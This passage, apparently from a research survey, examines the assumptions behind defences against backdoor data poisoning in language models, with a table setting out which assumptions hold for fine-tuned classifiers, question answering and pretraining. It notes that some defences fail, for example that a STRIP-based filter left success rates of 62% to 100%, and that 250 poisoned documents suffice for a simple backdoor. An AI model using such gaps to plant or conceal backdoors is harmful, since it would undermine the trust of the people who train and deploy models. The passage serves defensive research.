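The strongest evidence is for early learning in fine-tuned classifiers, which both Tang and colleagues and the MuScleLoRA researchers observed directly. The idea behind DBD, learning features without labels, works least well for language models. Pretraining already uses no labels, but the attacker's text supplies both the input and the tokens to predict, and models still learn the backdoor.

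| Assumption | Evidence from text | Not tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns poisoned examples early | Holds for fine-tuned classifiers | Single-pass pretraining |
| Poisoned examples form a separate group | Holds for question answering when all malicious answers share a sentence | Varied malicious answers |
| Poisoned examples are a minority | Plausible for web text, and GraCeFul relies on it | A fine-tuning set mostly from one hostile supplier |
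| Predictions for poisoned examples withstand perturbation | Mostly fails: a filter based on STRIP left success rates of 62% to 100% on SST-2 | Generated answers |
| A strengthened backdoor exposes the poison | Holds for the honeypot in classification | Generated answers and pretraining |
| The backdoor depends on wrong labels | Does not apply to pretraining | Fine-tuning on correct answers that carry a trigger |
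| Poisoned examples are few in absolute number | 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor, but attackers can add more | Certificates for pretraining |
| The trigger is the strongest feature | None | Any text task |
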